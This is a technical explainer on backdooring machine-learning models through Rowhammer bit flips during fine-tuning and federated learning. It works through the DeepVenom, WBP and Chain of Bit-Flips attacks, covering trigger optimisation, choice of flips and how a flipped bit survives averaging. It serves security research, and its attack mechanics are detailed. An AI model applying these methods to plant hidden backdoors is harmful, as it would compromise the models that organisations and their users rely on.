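# Rowhammer bit flips as a way to backdoor federated learning, and the limits of the threat

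## Federated learning, backdoors and memory faults

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate machines. Each machine, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes. A central server averages those changes into the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google. It was intended for phones, which hold photos and typed messages that people would rather not upload.

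In federated learning, the server depends on machines it does not control. Most research on this weakness assumes that someone who runs a client feeds it bad data or sends back bad changes. Newer research attacks the client's hardware. Rowhammer is a fault in ordinary computer memory that lets one program flip bits belonging to another, including bits that store a model's weights (the numbers it learns). Vuillod, Hector and colleagues (2026), in *Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips*, showed in simulation only how flipping a few bits on one client, repeatedly over a number of rounds, could plant a hidden behaviour in the model that all the clients share. Other researchers have flipped bits in real memory chips while a model trained, but on a single machine outside any federation.

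### A round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a typical round into five steps. The server picks some of the available clients. Those clients download the current weights and a training program, then train on their local data, usually by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples. The server collects the changes and then updates the shared model with their average.

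The standard averaging rule is FedAvg, short for Federated Averaging. Vuillod and colleagues use it in this form:

W(t+1) = W(t) + (λ/|P|) Σ Δk

Here W(t) is all the weights of the shared model at round t. P is the set of clients that the server selects for the round, with |P| clients out of the federation's |C|. Δk is client k's change, meaning its weights after local training minus the weights it downloaded. The server's learning rate, λ, sets how much of the average change the server applies. At λ = 1, the new shared model is the average of the |P| local models.

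If |P| = 5 and one client returns a weight 1.0 too high while the other four leave it unchanged, the shared weight rises by 0.2 when λ = 1. This dilution is the main obstacle to attacking through a single client. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reported early on that, under the naive approach, averaging cancelled most of the attacker's contribution and further training soon erased the rest.

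The equal-weight formula simplifies the original, in which McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the number of training examples it holds. A client with half of the round's data therefore counts for half of the average, however many other clients take part. With this weighting, an attacker would have much more influence than 1/|P| through a victim that holds a large share of the data, and less through one that holds a small share.

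### Many phones or a few institutions

Federations come in two broad kinds, and an attack that needs many rounds is realistic in only one of them.

In a cross-device federation, the clients are phones or sensors. Google trains features of its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple has used the method for its QuickType keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri". Avent and colleagues give typical sizes of between a million and ten billion devices in all, with 50 to 5,000 selected per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Engineers of such systems generally assume that each round draws a fresh sample of devices and that any one device will take part only once. For example, if the server selects 1,000 phones a round out of 100 million, a given phone has about a one in twenty chance of being selected at all over 5,000 rounds, so an attacker who compromised that phone would probably never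 get to take part in the training.

In a cross-silo federation, the clients are organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that want a joint model but cannot pool their records. There are typically 2 to 100 clients, they are almost always online, and each may take part in every round. A participation is a round for which the server selects the victim client, the one whose memory is under attack. Cross-silo victims can have dozens of participations, which makes these federations the most open to a patient attacker. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study with people who work on such systems, notes that the most prominent federations in production are cross-device and that researchers have studied cross-silo ones less.

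The labels do not fit every case. Vuillod and colleagues count even groups of just a few industrial sensors as cross-device learning. Their default experiment has 10 clients and selects 5 per round, so the victim participates every second round on average. Those numbers look far more like a consortium of institutions than a fleet of phones.

### Pretrained models, backdoors and triggers

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many developers download a pretrained model from a public platform such as Hugging Face. They replace its last layer or layers with new ones for their own categories, then fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on their own smaller dataset. Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues explain in *DeepVenom* that fine-tuning may adjust only the last few layers or all of them, and that adjusting all of them can give better results. A federation can fine-tune too,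 with every client starting from the same public model. This saves the participants a great deal of computing, but anyone who downloads the same file then knows nearly every weight the clients start with.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The model performs normally on other inputs, so its clean accuracy (its accuracy without the trigger) does not reveal the backdoor. The trigger can be small. Vuillod and colleagues compute in advance a pattern that fills a 10-by-10-pixel square in the bottom right corner of a 64-by-64 image, or 2.44% of its area.

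A targeted backdoor sends every triggered input to one class the attacker chooses, so that, for instance, any road sign with the trigger pattern on it is classified as a speed limit. An untargeted backdoor only has to produce any wrong answer. It is less useful to the attacker but requires less knowledge, because picking a target class requires knowing what the classes are. Cai, Zhang and colleagues chose an untargeted attack in *WBP* because their attacker knows the public pretrained model but not the task for which the victim is adapting it. Vuillod and colleagues make the same choice.

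The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate. For a targeted attack this is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. For an untargeted one it is the share that the model gets wrong, and a poor model gets plenty wrong without any attack. A classifier that guesses at random among ten equally common classes scores about 90% on the untargeted measure, against about 10% on the targeted one. This is a practical problem and not just a theoretical one. When Vuillod and colleagues enlarged their federation to 100 clients, the success rate started at 80%, because the model at that stage was only about 30% accurate. Roughly 70 of those 80 points are plain error. (The rest may come from the patch itself, since a pattern built to disturb the pretrained model could do some harm with no bits flipped at all.)

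An untargeted success rate means little without the clean accuracy and, ideally, the error rate on triggered inputs before the first bit flip. This is mostly not a problem when the model is accurate. In the ten-client federation, ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, reached 92.9% accuracy on traffic signs, so only about 7% of its predictions were ordinary errors that could inflate a success rate.

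### How Rowhammer flips a bit

Nearly all modern computers use DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) as their main memory. Each cell stores one bit as the presence or absence of charge in a tiny capacitor. The cells are arranged in rows, and each row has a wire called the wordline. To read any cell, the chip has to activate its whole row by raising the voltage on the wordline, which connects all the row's capacitors to the reading circuits at once. The cells drain into a buffer, which then writes the charge back.

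Capacitors leak charge, so the memory has to restore it at regular intervals. DDR3 memory refreshes every row within each 64-millisecond window. The newer DDR5 generation has a 32-millisecond window, according to *From Fleet to Lab* (2026).

Kim, Daly and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) that repeatedly activating one row makes some cells in the adjacent rows leak charge much faster. If such a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, the chip reads the opposite bit, and the refresh writes that wrong bit back. They tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and found flips in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. As few as 139,000 activations were enough to cause a flip. At the rate used in their tests, one every 55 nanoseconds, that many activations take under 8 milliseconds, well within the normal time between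 refreshes. Consistent with this, the errors disappeared when the researchers refreshed the memory at least once every 8 milliseconds.

Chips have since become denser, and their cells more fragile. Mutlu's *Retrospective* (2023) reports that around 10,000 activations can flip bits in recent chips when no protection is active. Manufacturers have added protections such as Target Row Refresh (extra refreshes for rows whose neighbours are activated unusually often) and error-correcting code (spare bits that help detect or repair flips), but Mutlu judged that nobody had yet found a solution that was both efficient and completely secure.

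Rowhammer is a security problem as well as a reliability problem because the program doing the hammering needs no special privileges. An operating system separates programs by giving each its own pages, which are 4-kilobyte blocks of memory, and blocking access to other programs' pages. Rowhammer gets around this because a program that accesses only its own pages can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which may hold another program's pages. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) point out in *RowHammer* that the same applies to separate virtual machines on one physical computer.

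The attacker cannot flip just any bit, though. The errors come from lost charge, so a given cell fails in only one direction, either from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, depending on which value its charged state represents. But the failures are repeatable: when Kim and colleagues ran the same test ten times, more than 70% of the failing cells failed every time. An attacker can learn beforehand which cells will flip and in which direction, but then has to get the right bit of the right weight into one of those cells. A page holds 1,024 weights of 32 bits each, or 32,768 bits, and the attack may require flipping exactly one of them.

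### What a flipped bit does to a weight

The models in the federated experiments store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign s, eight bits give the exponent e, and 23 bits give the mantissa m, the digits after the leading 1:

w = (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m

The weight 0.05, for example, equals 1.6 × 2^(−5). Its stored exponent is therefore 122, or 01111010 in binary.

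Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, work out the damage from each kind of flip. (They do so for a 16-bit format, but it has the same eight exponent bits.) A flip of the sign bit turns 0.05 into −0.05. A flip in the mantissa changes the weight by at most half its size. The exponent is different, because it is a power: adding 4 to the exponent multiplies the weight by 2^4. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the weight by the same factor. Applied to 0.05, the rule gives:

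| Place value of the exponent bit | Factor | Bit in 0.05 | 0.05 after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 256 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1 | 0.0000008 |
| 32 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0 | 1.7 × 10^37 |

Flipping a lower exponent bit can multiply a weight by an enormous factor, but a weight smaller than 2 in absolute size will stay below 2. Its stored exponent is 127 or less, so the exponent's top bit is 0, and only flipping that bit can bring the weight to 2 or beyond. Most trained weights are this small, so the main danger is a flip of the top bit, which makes a weight so large that it swamps everything the network computes downstream. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) found that only flips from 0 to 1 caused indiscriminate damage, and that the exponent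 bits, especially the top one, were responsible. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), a single well-chosen exponent flip reduced each of three language models to 0% accuracy, and one of them produced multilingual gibberish.

Flipping a high exponent bit is ideal for sabotage but useless for a backdoor, because the owner would notice at once. Vuillod and colleagues therefore flip only the three lowest exponent bits, which change a weight by a factor of 2, 4 or 16, and the first bit of the mantissa. A weight that jumps from 0.05 to 0.8 stands out from its neighbours and can change how a layer responds to the trigger, while the rest of the model still works. Multiplying 0.0001 by 16 has almost no effect, so the attacker has to pick weights that are large enough for the flip to matter.

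### What the attacker can do and what stays hidden

The victim client in this scenario is honest. Its owner runs the correct software on genuine data and sends the server the result. The attacker's only access is through co-location, which means running an ordinary, unprivileged program on the same physical machine. The attacker can use this program to disturb the memory but cannot read the client's training data or change the learning rate, the optimiser or any other training setting.

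The attacker has the public pretrained model, exactly as the federation first downloaded it, and some of the public data used to train it. Vuillod and colleagues assume that the attacker knows little or nothing about the federation's own task but does know |P|, which their method, Chain of Bit-Flips, needs to plan around dilution. In *DeepVenom*, Cai and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker, who knows the victim's task and has a very small portion of the data. This extra knowledge allows a targeted backdoor.

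Co-location is the most demanding of these assumptions. *What Are the Prerequisites?*, a project page about a related bit-flip attack named OneFlip, lists malware, compromised cloud instances and shared servers as ways to achieve it. Co-location is more plausible for an institution that trains on a rented machine alongside other customers than for a hospital with its own locked server, which the intruder would first have to break into. An intruder with administrator rights could overwrite the weights directly, without Rowhammer. The technique is therefore worth the effort only for someone who can run a program on the machine but cannot gain further access.

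The weights also have to be in ordinary main memory when the flip happens. A client that trains on a graphics card keeps its working weights in the card's own memory, so Cai and colleagues mainly attacked fine-tuning on CPUs. The attacker has to cause the flip while the client is training, so they need at least a rough idea of when that is.

Fine-tuning keeps changing the weights, and the attacker still cannot see the new values. A plan based on the downloaded public model therefore works only if each chosen bit still has its original value when the attacker tries to flip it.

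## Experiments on real machines: bit-flip backdoors during ordinary fine-tuning

A bit flip in main memory is temporary, because reloading the model from disk restores the original weights. A flip during training could last much longer, since the training program eventually saves the current weights, but further training may undo the change.

In 2022, Cai, Zhang and Yao, in *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory*, flipped exponent bits in feature maps, the intermediate values that a network computes for each image. They did this to the feature maps of one class during training, so that the model learned to associate the distorted values with that class. To find a trigger that had the same effect as the distortion, they queried the finished model, trying each pixel of a small square in black and in white and keeping whichever made the model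 more confident in the target class. Across five combinations of model and dataset, the attack succeeded 99.98% of the time on average and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. The same search on a model trained without faults gave a pattern that worked less than 25% of the time.

Cai and colleagues assumed that Rowhammer could deliver these flips, and they respected limits such as one flip per page. But the number of flips is a problem, because a network recomputes its feature maps for every batch of images and the attacker has to keep flipping bits. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images. Ten passes through it in batches of 64 make about 7,800 batches, so one flip in each of 64 channels per batch would take roughly 500,000 flips. The attack still worked when they disturbed only a tenth of the batches, but that would take about 50,000 flips.

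Weights are a better target because they stay in memory for the whole training run and each training step adjusts them only slightly, so a single flip can keep affecting the model.

### DeepVenom: planning the flips on substitute models

*DeepVenom* (Cai et al., 2024) targets the model's weights during fine-tuning. Earlier bit-flip backdoors for finished models were of little use here because they relied on knowing every weight, especially those in the last layer. In fine-tuning, the victim replaces that layer with one that starts from random values.

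They confirmed this by adapting two older attacks, TBT and ProFlip, to fine-tuning. Both succeeded more than 93% of the time on the attacker's own copy of the model. On the victim's copy of a vision transformer (ViT, a type of image classifier), their success rates were 2.2% and 1.4%. On ResNet-18 the rates were 48.3% and 57.6%, but the triggers alone, with no flips, worked 51.1% and 44.6% of the time. Only 51% to 60% of the planned flips were possible, because fine-tuning had already changed the other bits.

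In DeepVenom, the attacker builds a substitute for the victim's model by downloading the same public model, attaching a new last layer for the victim's task and fine-tuning the result on a small part of the victim's data, 5% by default. The attacker then uses the substitute to find a trigger and a set of bit flips that do not depend on the last layer's exact weights.

The search starts from the values that the network passes to its last layer. Some of these are much larger for images of the target class than for other images, and Cai and colleagues call the most distinctive ones signature neurons. They used 20 for ResNet-18 and up to 100 for other models. If an image with the trigger activates the same neurons as a genuine image of the target class, the victim's last layer will probably assign it to that class, whatever the layer's weights are. The attacker first optimises the trigger to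 activate the signature neurons, then looks for bit flips that strengthen the effect.

To rank the possible flips, the attacker computes a loss with two parts: how far triggered images fall short of activating the signature neurons, and how badly the model does on clean images. The effect of a flip on the loss L is approximately

Δw × ∂L/∂w

where Δw is the change that the flip makes to the weight and ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. This is only a rough guide for a jump as large as a factor of 16, so the attacker uses it to make a shortlist of ten bits per layer, then tries each one and measures the loss directly. The attacker keeps the flip that gives the lowest loss and repeats the search until the backdoor works on the substitute.

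Two fine-tuning runs from the same public model can end up with somewhat different signature neurons, so a single substitute can be an unreliable guide to the victim's model. Cai and colleagues therefore trained five substitutes in parallel, each with a different random last layer. They averaged the losses and accepted only bits that they could flip in all five models. This raised success on the victim's model by 12% on average compared with using a single substitute.

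### Bits that training rarely changes

The plan also requires each bit to have its expected value when the attacker hammers it. Vuillod and colleagues call this the stability assumption, and all the attacks on weights during training depend on it.

Cai and colleagues compared weights bit by bit before and after fine-tuning. About half of the mantissa bits changed. The sign bit was stable, but they judged the effect of flipping it too small to be useful. In the exponent, zeros in the three lowest bits and the top bit seldom became ones. Flipping the top bit breaks the training run, so only the three lowest exponent bits were left as targets.

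Exponent bits are this stable because they change only when the weight moves into a different range. For a weight of 0.05, flipping the exponent bit with place value 4 multiplies the weight by 16. That bit stays 0 as long as the weight is between about 0.0078 and 0.125, so training would have to increase the weight 2.5-fold, or shrink it more than sixfold, to change the bit. The lowest exponent bit is less stable because it changes as soon as the weight leaves the range from 0.031 to 0.0625.

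The assumption depends on how far weights move during fine-tuning, which depends heavily on the learning rate. Vuillod and colleagues point out that *DeepVenom* never states the assumption formally but relies on particularly low learning rates. At those rates the assumption largely held, and nearly 100% of the planned flips were possible in the victims' models. This does not guarantee a backdoor, because the flips must also affect the victim's model the same way they affect the substitutes.

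### Repeated flips to counter forgetting

Neural networks tend to lose an old skill while training on something else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model can also lose a backdoor this way, because the victim's clean data don't reinforce its response to the trigger.

DeepVenom counters this by flipping more bits later in training. During the rehearsal, the attacker tests the backdoor every 100 training steps. If its success rate has fallen below 97%, the attacker computes a new trigger and another small group of flips for that step. The attacker then makes the flips at the same steps in the victim's fine-tuning, and needs only the last trigger to activate the backdoor in the finished model.

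Most of the flips come early in the attack. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the first group had eight flips, the second had two and the third had one. For the vision transformer, the first two groups had 20 and 18 flips, and the next eight had one or two each. Cai and colleagues think the later flips mainly correct a backdoor that the first group already created.

With only the first group of flips and no corrections, though, success at the end of fine-tuning fell to 51.5% for VGG-16 (an older and much larger image classifier) and 36.5% for ResNet-50. In the full attack, both ended at about 99% or higher.

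The timetable does not have to match the victim's training exactly. When the attacker started at a different point and left a fixed interval between groups of flips, the attack's success rate on VGG-16 changed by less than 2 points for any start within the first 90% of fine-tuning. Starting at the very end worked less well because fine-tuning finished before some of the flips could happen.

### Results on two machines

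Cai and colleagues carried out the attack on two ordinary computers, one with 16 gigabytes of DDR3 memory from Hynix and one with 8 gigabytes of DDR4 from Samsung. After mapping the flippable cells, the attacker's program had to place each chosen bit in a suitable one. *ROBBIN* (2026) reports that only 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, in a pattern that differs from one device to the next. On the DDR4 machine, the attacker also had to get around Target Row Refresh. Cai and colleagues still reported a flip accuracy above 99%.

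They then ran ten attacks on each of five combinations of model and task, using the same timetable each time. This table gives the averages on the victims' models:

| Model and task | Total flips | Success, trigger alone | Success, trigger and flips | Clean accuracy without and with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% | 99.8% / 99.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% | 80.3% / 80.2% |
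| ResNet-18, SVHN | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% | 98.4% / 98.3% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% | 85.8% / 85.5% |

The targeted backdoor had an average success rate of 97.8% and required between 11 and 49 bit flips among millions of weights. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

The trigger-alone column helps separate the effect of the flips from the effect of the trigger. On ResNet-18 with SVHN, the trigger alone sends more than half of the images to the attacker's class, and the 11 flips add about 42 percentage points. A triggered image can fool even a model that nobody tampered with, because the attacker optimised the pattern against very similar models. The triggers in the first four rows were also large, covering 9.76% of the image.

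The vision transformer result shows the effect of the bit flips more clearly. The trigger covered only 0.51% of the image and had almost no effect on its own (random guessing among 100 classes would score 1%), so nearly all of the 97% success rate depends on the flips.

### Where DeepVenom weakens

The attack is more sensitive to the victim's training settings than the main results suggest. By default, the victim and the attacker's substitutes all used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The researchers then kept the planned flips but switched the victim to SGD (stochastic gradient descent, which applies one learning rate to all weights) with a learning rate of 0.001. Success for ResNet-18 on SVHN dropped from 95.8% to 58.0%.

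That is only 4.5 points above the score of the trigger alone in the default setting. The comparison is rough because nobody reported a trigger-only score for the SGD run, but the flips probably contributed little by the end. Cai and colleagues suggest that the short timetable was part of the reason, because the victim kept training for a long time after the third group of flips with no further correction. The same change had less effect on other models. ResNet-50 stayed at 98.3%, while the vision transformer fell to 82.2%.

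This weakness matters for federated learning because Vuillod and colleagues also use SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 in their default federation. DeepVenom's headline average was measured with a different optimiser.

The attack also depends on having enough of the victim's data. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 95.6% with 3% of the data, 87.4% with 2%, and 47.8% with 1%, which is 500 images, or about 50 per class. The default trigger achieves about 47.8% with no flips. For the vision transformer, 1% of the data gave an average of 40.2% with a standard deviation of 37.3 points, so the attack worked in some runs and failed in others. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer needs either some of the victim's own data or a good public equivalent. Public data may be easy to find for traffic signs, but it would be much harder to find for a hospital's scans.

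All the physical attacks were on CPU training. The researchers also tried the same planned flips on two models training on an Nvidia A40 graphics card, but they changed those bits in software. Success rates stayed within 1.4 points of the CPU results, so the choice of bits carries over to training on a graphics card. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could flip those bits in the card's memory.

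The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper, but its reviewers listed the restriction to CPUs as a concern. They also thought the assumptions about co-location, access to data and knowledge of the training schedule could be hard to satisfy in practice.

### WBP: a backdoor for an unknown task

Weight Bit Poisoning (WBP) does not require the victim's data. Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker has only the public model and a limited set of images from the task the model was originally trained on.

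An attacker who doesn't know the victim's classes cannot use DeepVenom's signature neurons, but still has the pretrained part of the network. This part turns each image into a list of numbers, its output representation, and passes that to the victim's new last layer, which divides the space of possible representations into classes. If the trigger pushes an image's representation far from where clean images normally end up, it will probably cross a boundary into a wrong class. The attacker cannot predict which one, so the backdoor has to be untargeted.

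Earlier attackers who controlled pretraining solved a similar problem by tying the trigger to one fixed, unusual representation, which works when the attacker can retrain millions of weights. When Cai and colleagues tried this with bit flips in VGG-16, 500 flips gave a success rate of 1.8%. Moving a representation to one exact place takes far too many flips, but a few dozen are enough to move it away in whichever direction is easiest.

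WBP measures the separation with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic for the distance between two probability distributions. Suppose the attacker runs m images through the model without the trigger, giving representations x1 to xm, and m images with it, giving y1 to ym. Then

MMD² = (1/m²) [Σ k(xi, xj) + Σ k(yi, yj) − 2 Σ k(xi, yj)]

Each sum runs over all pairs i and j from 1 to m. The function k, called the kernel, measures the similarity of two representations. It is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The first two sums measure similarity within each group, and the third measures similarity between the groups. If the average similarity is 0.8 both within and between the groups, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 0. If the trigger reduces the similarity between the groups to 0.1, MMD² rises to 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.4.

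Cai and colleagues prefer MMD to simpler measures, such as the mean squared error, because it can detect complicated differences in how the two groups are distributed. That is plausible, but their experiments compare it only with the fixed-representation method, so they do not show how much MMD itself adds.

### Choosing the trigger and the bits in turn

The best trigger depends on which bits the attacker will flip, and the best bits depend on the trigger. WBP deals with this by alternating between them. In each iteration, the attacker first adjusts the trigger for the current weights to minimise

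trigger loss = 1 − MMD²(triggered, clean)

The attacker then keeps the trigger fixed and looks for one bit to flip, using a loss with an extra term:

bit loss = 1 − MMD²(triggered, clean) + α MMD²(clean after the flips, clean before the flips)

The extra term penalises flips that disturb the representations of clean images, because such flips would damage the model's ordinary accuracy. The experiments set α to 1. As in DeepVenom, the attacker makes a shortlist from the slopes, considers only the three lowest exponent bits and chooses the flip that reduces the loss most. The next iteration starts from the flipped model and the existing trigger. The attacker does all this offline, using 256 images from ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which the models were pretrained.

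Choosing one bit at a time can leave flips in the plan that later ones have made unnecessary. WBP therefore has a pruning stage, which scores a set of n flips by

(1 − bit loss) × (1 + β/n)

with β = 3 in the main experiments. The attacker tries removing each flip, makes the removal that gives the highest score and stops when no removal improves it. The second factor rewards smaller sets. Going from 27 flips to 26 is worthwhile only if the first factor falls by less than about 0.4%, but going from 12 to 11 is worthwhile if it falls by less than about 1.8%. So pruning tolerates larger losses as the set shrinks.

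### WBP's results and how to read them

Cai and colleagues tested six models on four tasks each, or 24 settings. WBP needed 49.6 flips on average and succeeded 99.6% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.2 points. Pruning reduced the average to 26.2 flips, with a success rate of 99.3%. The effect of pruning differed considerably between models:

| Model | Flips before pruning | Flips after pruning | Lowest success rate on any task after pruning |
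|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 61 | 27 | 97.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 27 | 11 | 98.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 37 | 26 | 96.7% |
| EfficientNet | 58 | 16 | 98.5% |
| ViT | 50 | 29 | 100.0% |
| DeiT | 65 | 48 | 97.7% |

For each model, one set of flips worked on all four tasks. This is the most worrying part of the result, because an attacker could prepare one set of flips for a popular public model and use it against anyone who fine-tunes that model. Changing the victim's training settings also weakened the attack less than it did in DeepVenom. In tests of four models with six combinations of optimiser and learning rate, the pruned attack averaged 98.0%. The lowest result was 74.4%, for DeiT, a second vision transformer, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.00005.

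It would be wrong to conclude that WBP is simply a stronger attack than DeepVenom, however. Producing any wrong answer is easier than producing a chosen one, and the paper does not give trigger-only baselines for its main results. (The trigger probably did little alone on at least one model: in a test of a defence that protected ResNet-18's 1,000 most critical weights, the success rate was only 3.9%.)

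WBP also calculates its success rate in an unusual way. In four models fine-tuned on traffic signs, the triggered images all ended up in one class, which the attacker had not chosen and which differed between models. WBP's success rate excludes images that really belong to that class, since the model would still classify them correctly. On a task with ten equally common classes, a backdoor that sends every triggered image to one class would therefore score 100% in WBP but 90% as a plain error rate. Vuillod and colleagues use the plain error rate, so the percentages for WBP and the federated attack are not directly comparable.

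The two papers also differ on whether WBP attacks 32-bit or 64-bit weights. Vuillod and colleagues say 64-bit, but the WBP paper discusses which bits to flip in 32-bit weights. The description that Cai and colleagues published with their code doesn't settle the question, but it shows that they used PyTorch, a software library that stores weights in 32 bits by default, so 32 bits seems more likely. The format would not change the basic attack much, because flipping the three lowest exponent bits has the same effect in both. A page would hold 512 64-bit weights instead of 1,024 32-bit weights, which would make it slightly easier to plan at most one flip per page.

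According to the same description, WBP's flipping stage was a simulation. The researchers mapped the flippable cells in real DDR4 modules but did not report how reliably they could flip the chosen bits during training. The evidence that an attacker can physically make these flips while a model trains therefore comes mainly from DeepVenom.

### From a temporary fault to a lasting backdoor

The experiments are strong evidence that a momentary memory fault can leave a permanent backdoor. The attacker can stop hammering after the last planned flip, because training continues from the altered weight, usually changes it only a little, and saves it in the finished model.

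More training does not reliably remove the backdoor either. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned four WBP victims for 50,000 steps instead of 5,000, the average success rate was still 97.5%. In DeepVenom, continuing to train two finished models on clean data reduced the success rate by at most 1.3 percentage points.

But these results all come from a single copy of the model, where each training step starts from the weights that the previous step left in memory. In a federation, averaging dilutes the alteration at the end of the round, and the client's next download replaces its weights with the averaged ones. Vuillod and colleagues applied a list of flips chosen by WBP's method, unchanged, in a simulated federation with five clients per round, and the flips failed to implant an effective backdoor.

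## Analysis on paper: how much of a flipped bit survives averaging

Simple arithmetic shows why those unchanged flips failed. Suppose every client in a round downloads the same weight w, and a flip multiplies the victim client's copy by m. If the other |P| − 1 clients return w unchanged, and the victim's own training leaves the flipped value alone, the server's average is

((|P| − 1)w + mw)/|P| = w × (1 + (m − 1)/|P|)

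With five clients in the round, a flip that multiplies the victim's weight by 16 multiplies the shared weight by 1 + 15/5 = 4. With ten clients the factor is 2.5, and with 100 it is 1.15. Flips that shrink a weight change the shared weight less. Dividing the victim's copy by 16 lowers the shared weight by 19% with five clients and by under 1% with 100.

This assumes a server learning rate λ of 1 and equal client weights. For another learning rate, (m − 1)/|P| becomes λ(m − 1)/|P|. If the server weights clients by how much data they have, the victim's share of the round's data replaces 1/|P|.

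A bigger flip cannot make up for this dilution. To move a shared weight from 0.064 to 1.024 in one round of five clients, the victim would have to return 5 × 1.024 − 4 × 0.064 = 4.864, but flipping any usable bit leaves a small weight below 2. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the attacker controls the client's software and can scale up its update before sending it. Vuillod and colleagues simulated the equivalent by multiplying the effect of each flip by |P|, and the backdoor worked. So dilution was the obstacle, but an attacker using only Rowhammer cannot scale up a flip's effect in this way.

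Averaging also protects federations from accidental faults. *FRL-FI* (2022), a simulation study of bit flips in navigation systems that learn together, found that the server smoothed out faults in a single agent and that the other agents helped the faulty one recover. An attacker therefore has to change the same weight repeatedly.

### The planning rule of Chain of Bit-Flips

In Chain of Bit-Flips (CoBF), the attacker first uses WBP's method to list the intended flips. For each one, the value the weight would have after the flip becomes the target for that weight in the shared model. The attacker then plans a chain of flips that should bring the shared weight to within a tolerance ε of the target.

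At each step, the attacker chooses from the intended bit and the usable bits below it, taking the highest one that still has the intended bit's starting value. To enlarge the weight, this means the highest usable bit that is still 0. If all three low exponent bits are already 1, the attacker uses the first mantissa bit. The attacker then predicts the result with the averaging formula and repeats the step from the predicted value. These steps all take place before the attack, and the attacker never sees the real shared weight.

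Vuillod and colleagues illustrate the method with a ResNet-18 weight that starts at 0.064. Its exponent bit with place value 4 is 0, so the intended flip multiplies it by 16 and the target is 1.024. The steps below are an independent calculation from the published rule, with |P| = 5 and ε = 0.1:

| Participation | Shared weight before | Place value of flipped bit | Victim's weight after the flip | Shared weight after averaging |
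|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 4 (×16) | 1.024 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.256 | 2 (×4) | 1.024 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 2 (×4) | 1.638 | 0.655 |
| 4 | 0.655 | 1 (×2) | 1.311 | 0.786 |
| 5 | 0.786 | 1 (×2) | 1.573 | 0.944 |

The chain stops at 0.944, 0.08 from the target, after five flips instead of the intended one. The flips get weaker as the shared weight grows. Once the weight passes 0.125, its place-value-4 bit is already 1, so flipping that bit can't increase the weight. Past 0.5, only a doubling is left.

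The paper gives this weight's goal as 0.913, which doesn't match the 1.024 that the flip produces. A second weight in the same illustration starts at −0.111, so its target should be −1.776, but the printed rule takes it to −1.523 in nine flips and then has no usable bit left. The paper gives its goal as −1.538, close to that value. Both published goals may therefore be roughly the values the weights reached, including some drift from training.

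If the tolerance is too small, a weight can jump over the accepted range. With ε = 0.05 and five clients, the 0.064 weight would go from 0.944 to 1.132, which is above the range, and every later flip would take it further away. Because ε is an absolute distance, small weights need few flips. A weight of 0.03 has a target of 0.48 and reaches it in two.

### More clients per round, more flips

The same calculation for larger rounds gives:

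| Clients per round | ×16 flips | ×4 flips | ×2 flips | Total for the 0.064 weight | Published average per intended flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 46 | 62 | 113 | none |

In the published averages for ResNet-18, 36 intended flips became 165 with five clients per round and 347 with ten. One weight can't confirm an average over 36, but the numbers are close and both roughly double from |P| = 5 to |P| = 10. The averages are a little lower, which makes sense because the 0.03 weight needs only two flips with five clients and five with ten.

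For large rounds, the total grows in proportion to |P|. Each flip raises the shared weight by a fraction (m − 1)/|P|, so growing by a ratio r takes about |P| × ln(r)/(m − 1) flips. Adding up the three stages for the 0.064 weight gives

|P| × [ln(0.125/0.064)/15 + ln(0.5/0.125)/3 + ln(0.924/0.5)/1] ≈ 1.12 |P|

More than half of this comes from the last term, where the attacker can use only doublings to raise the weight from 0.5 to 0.924.

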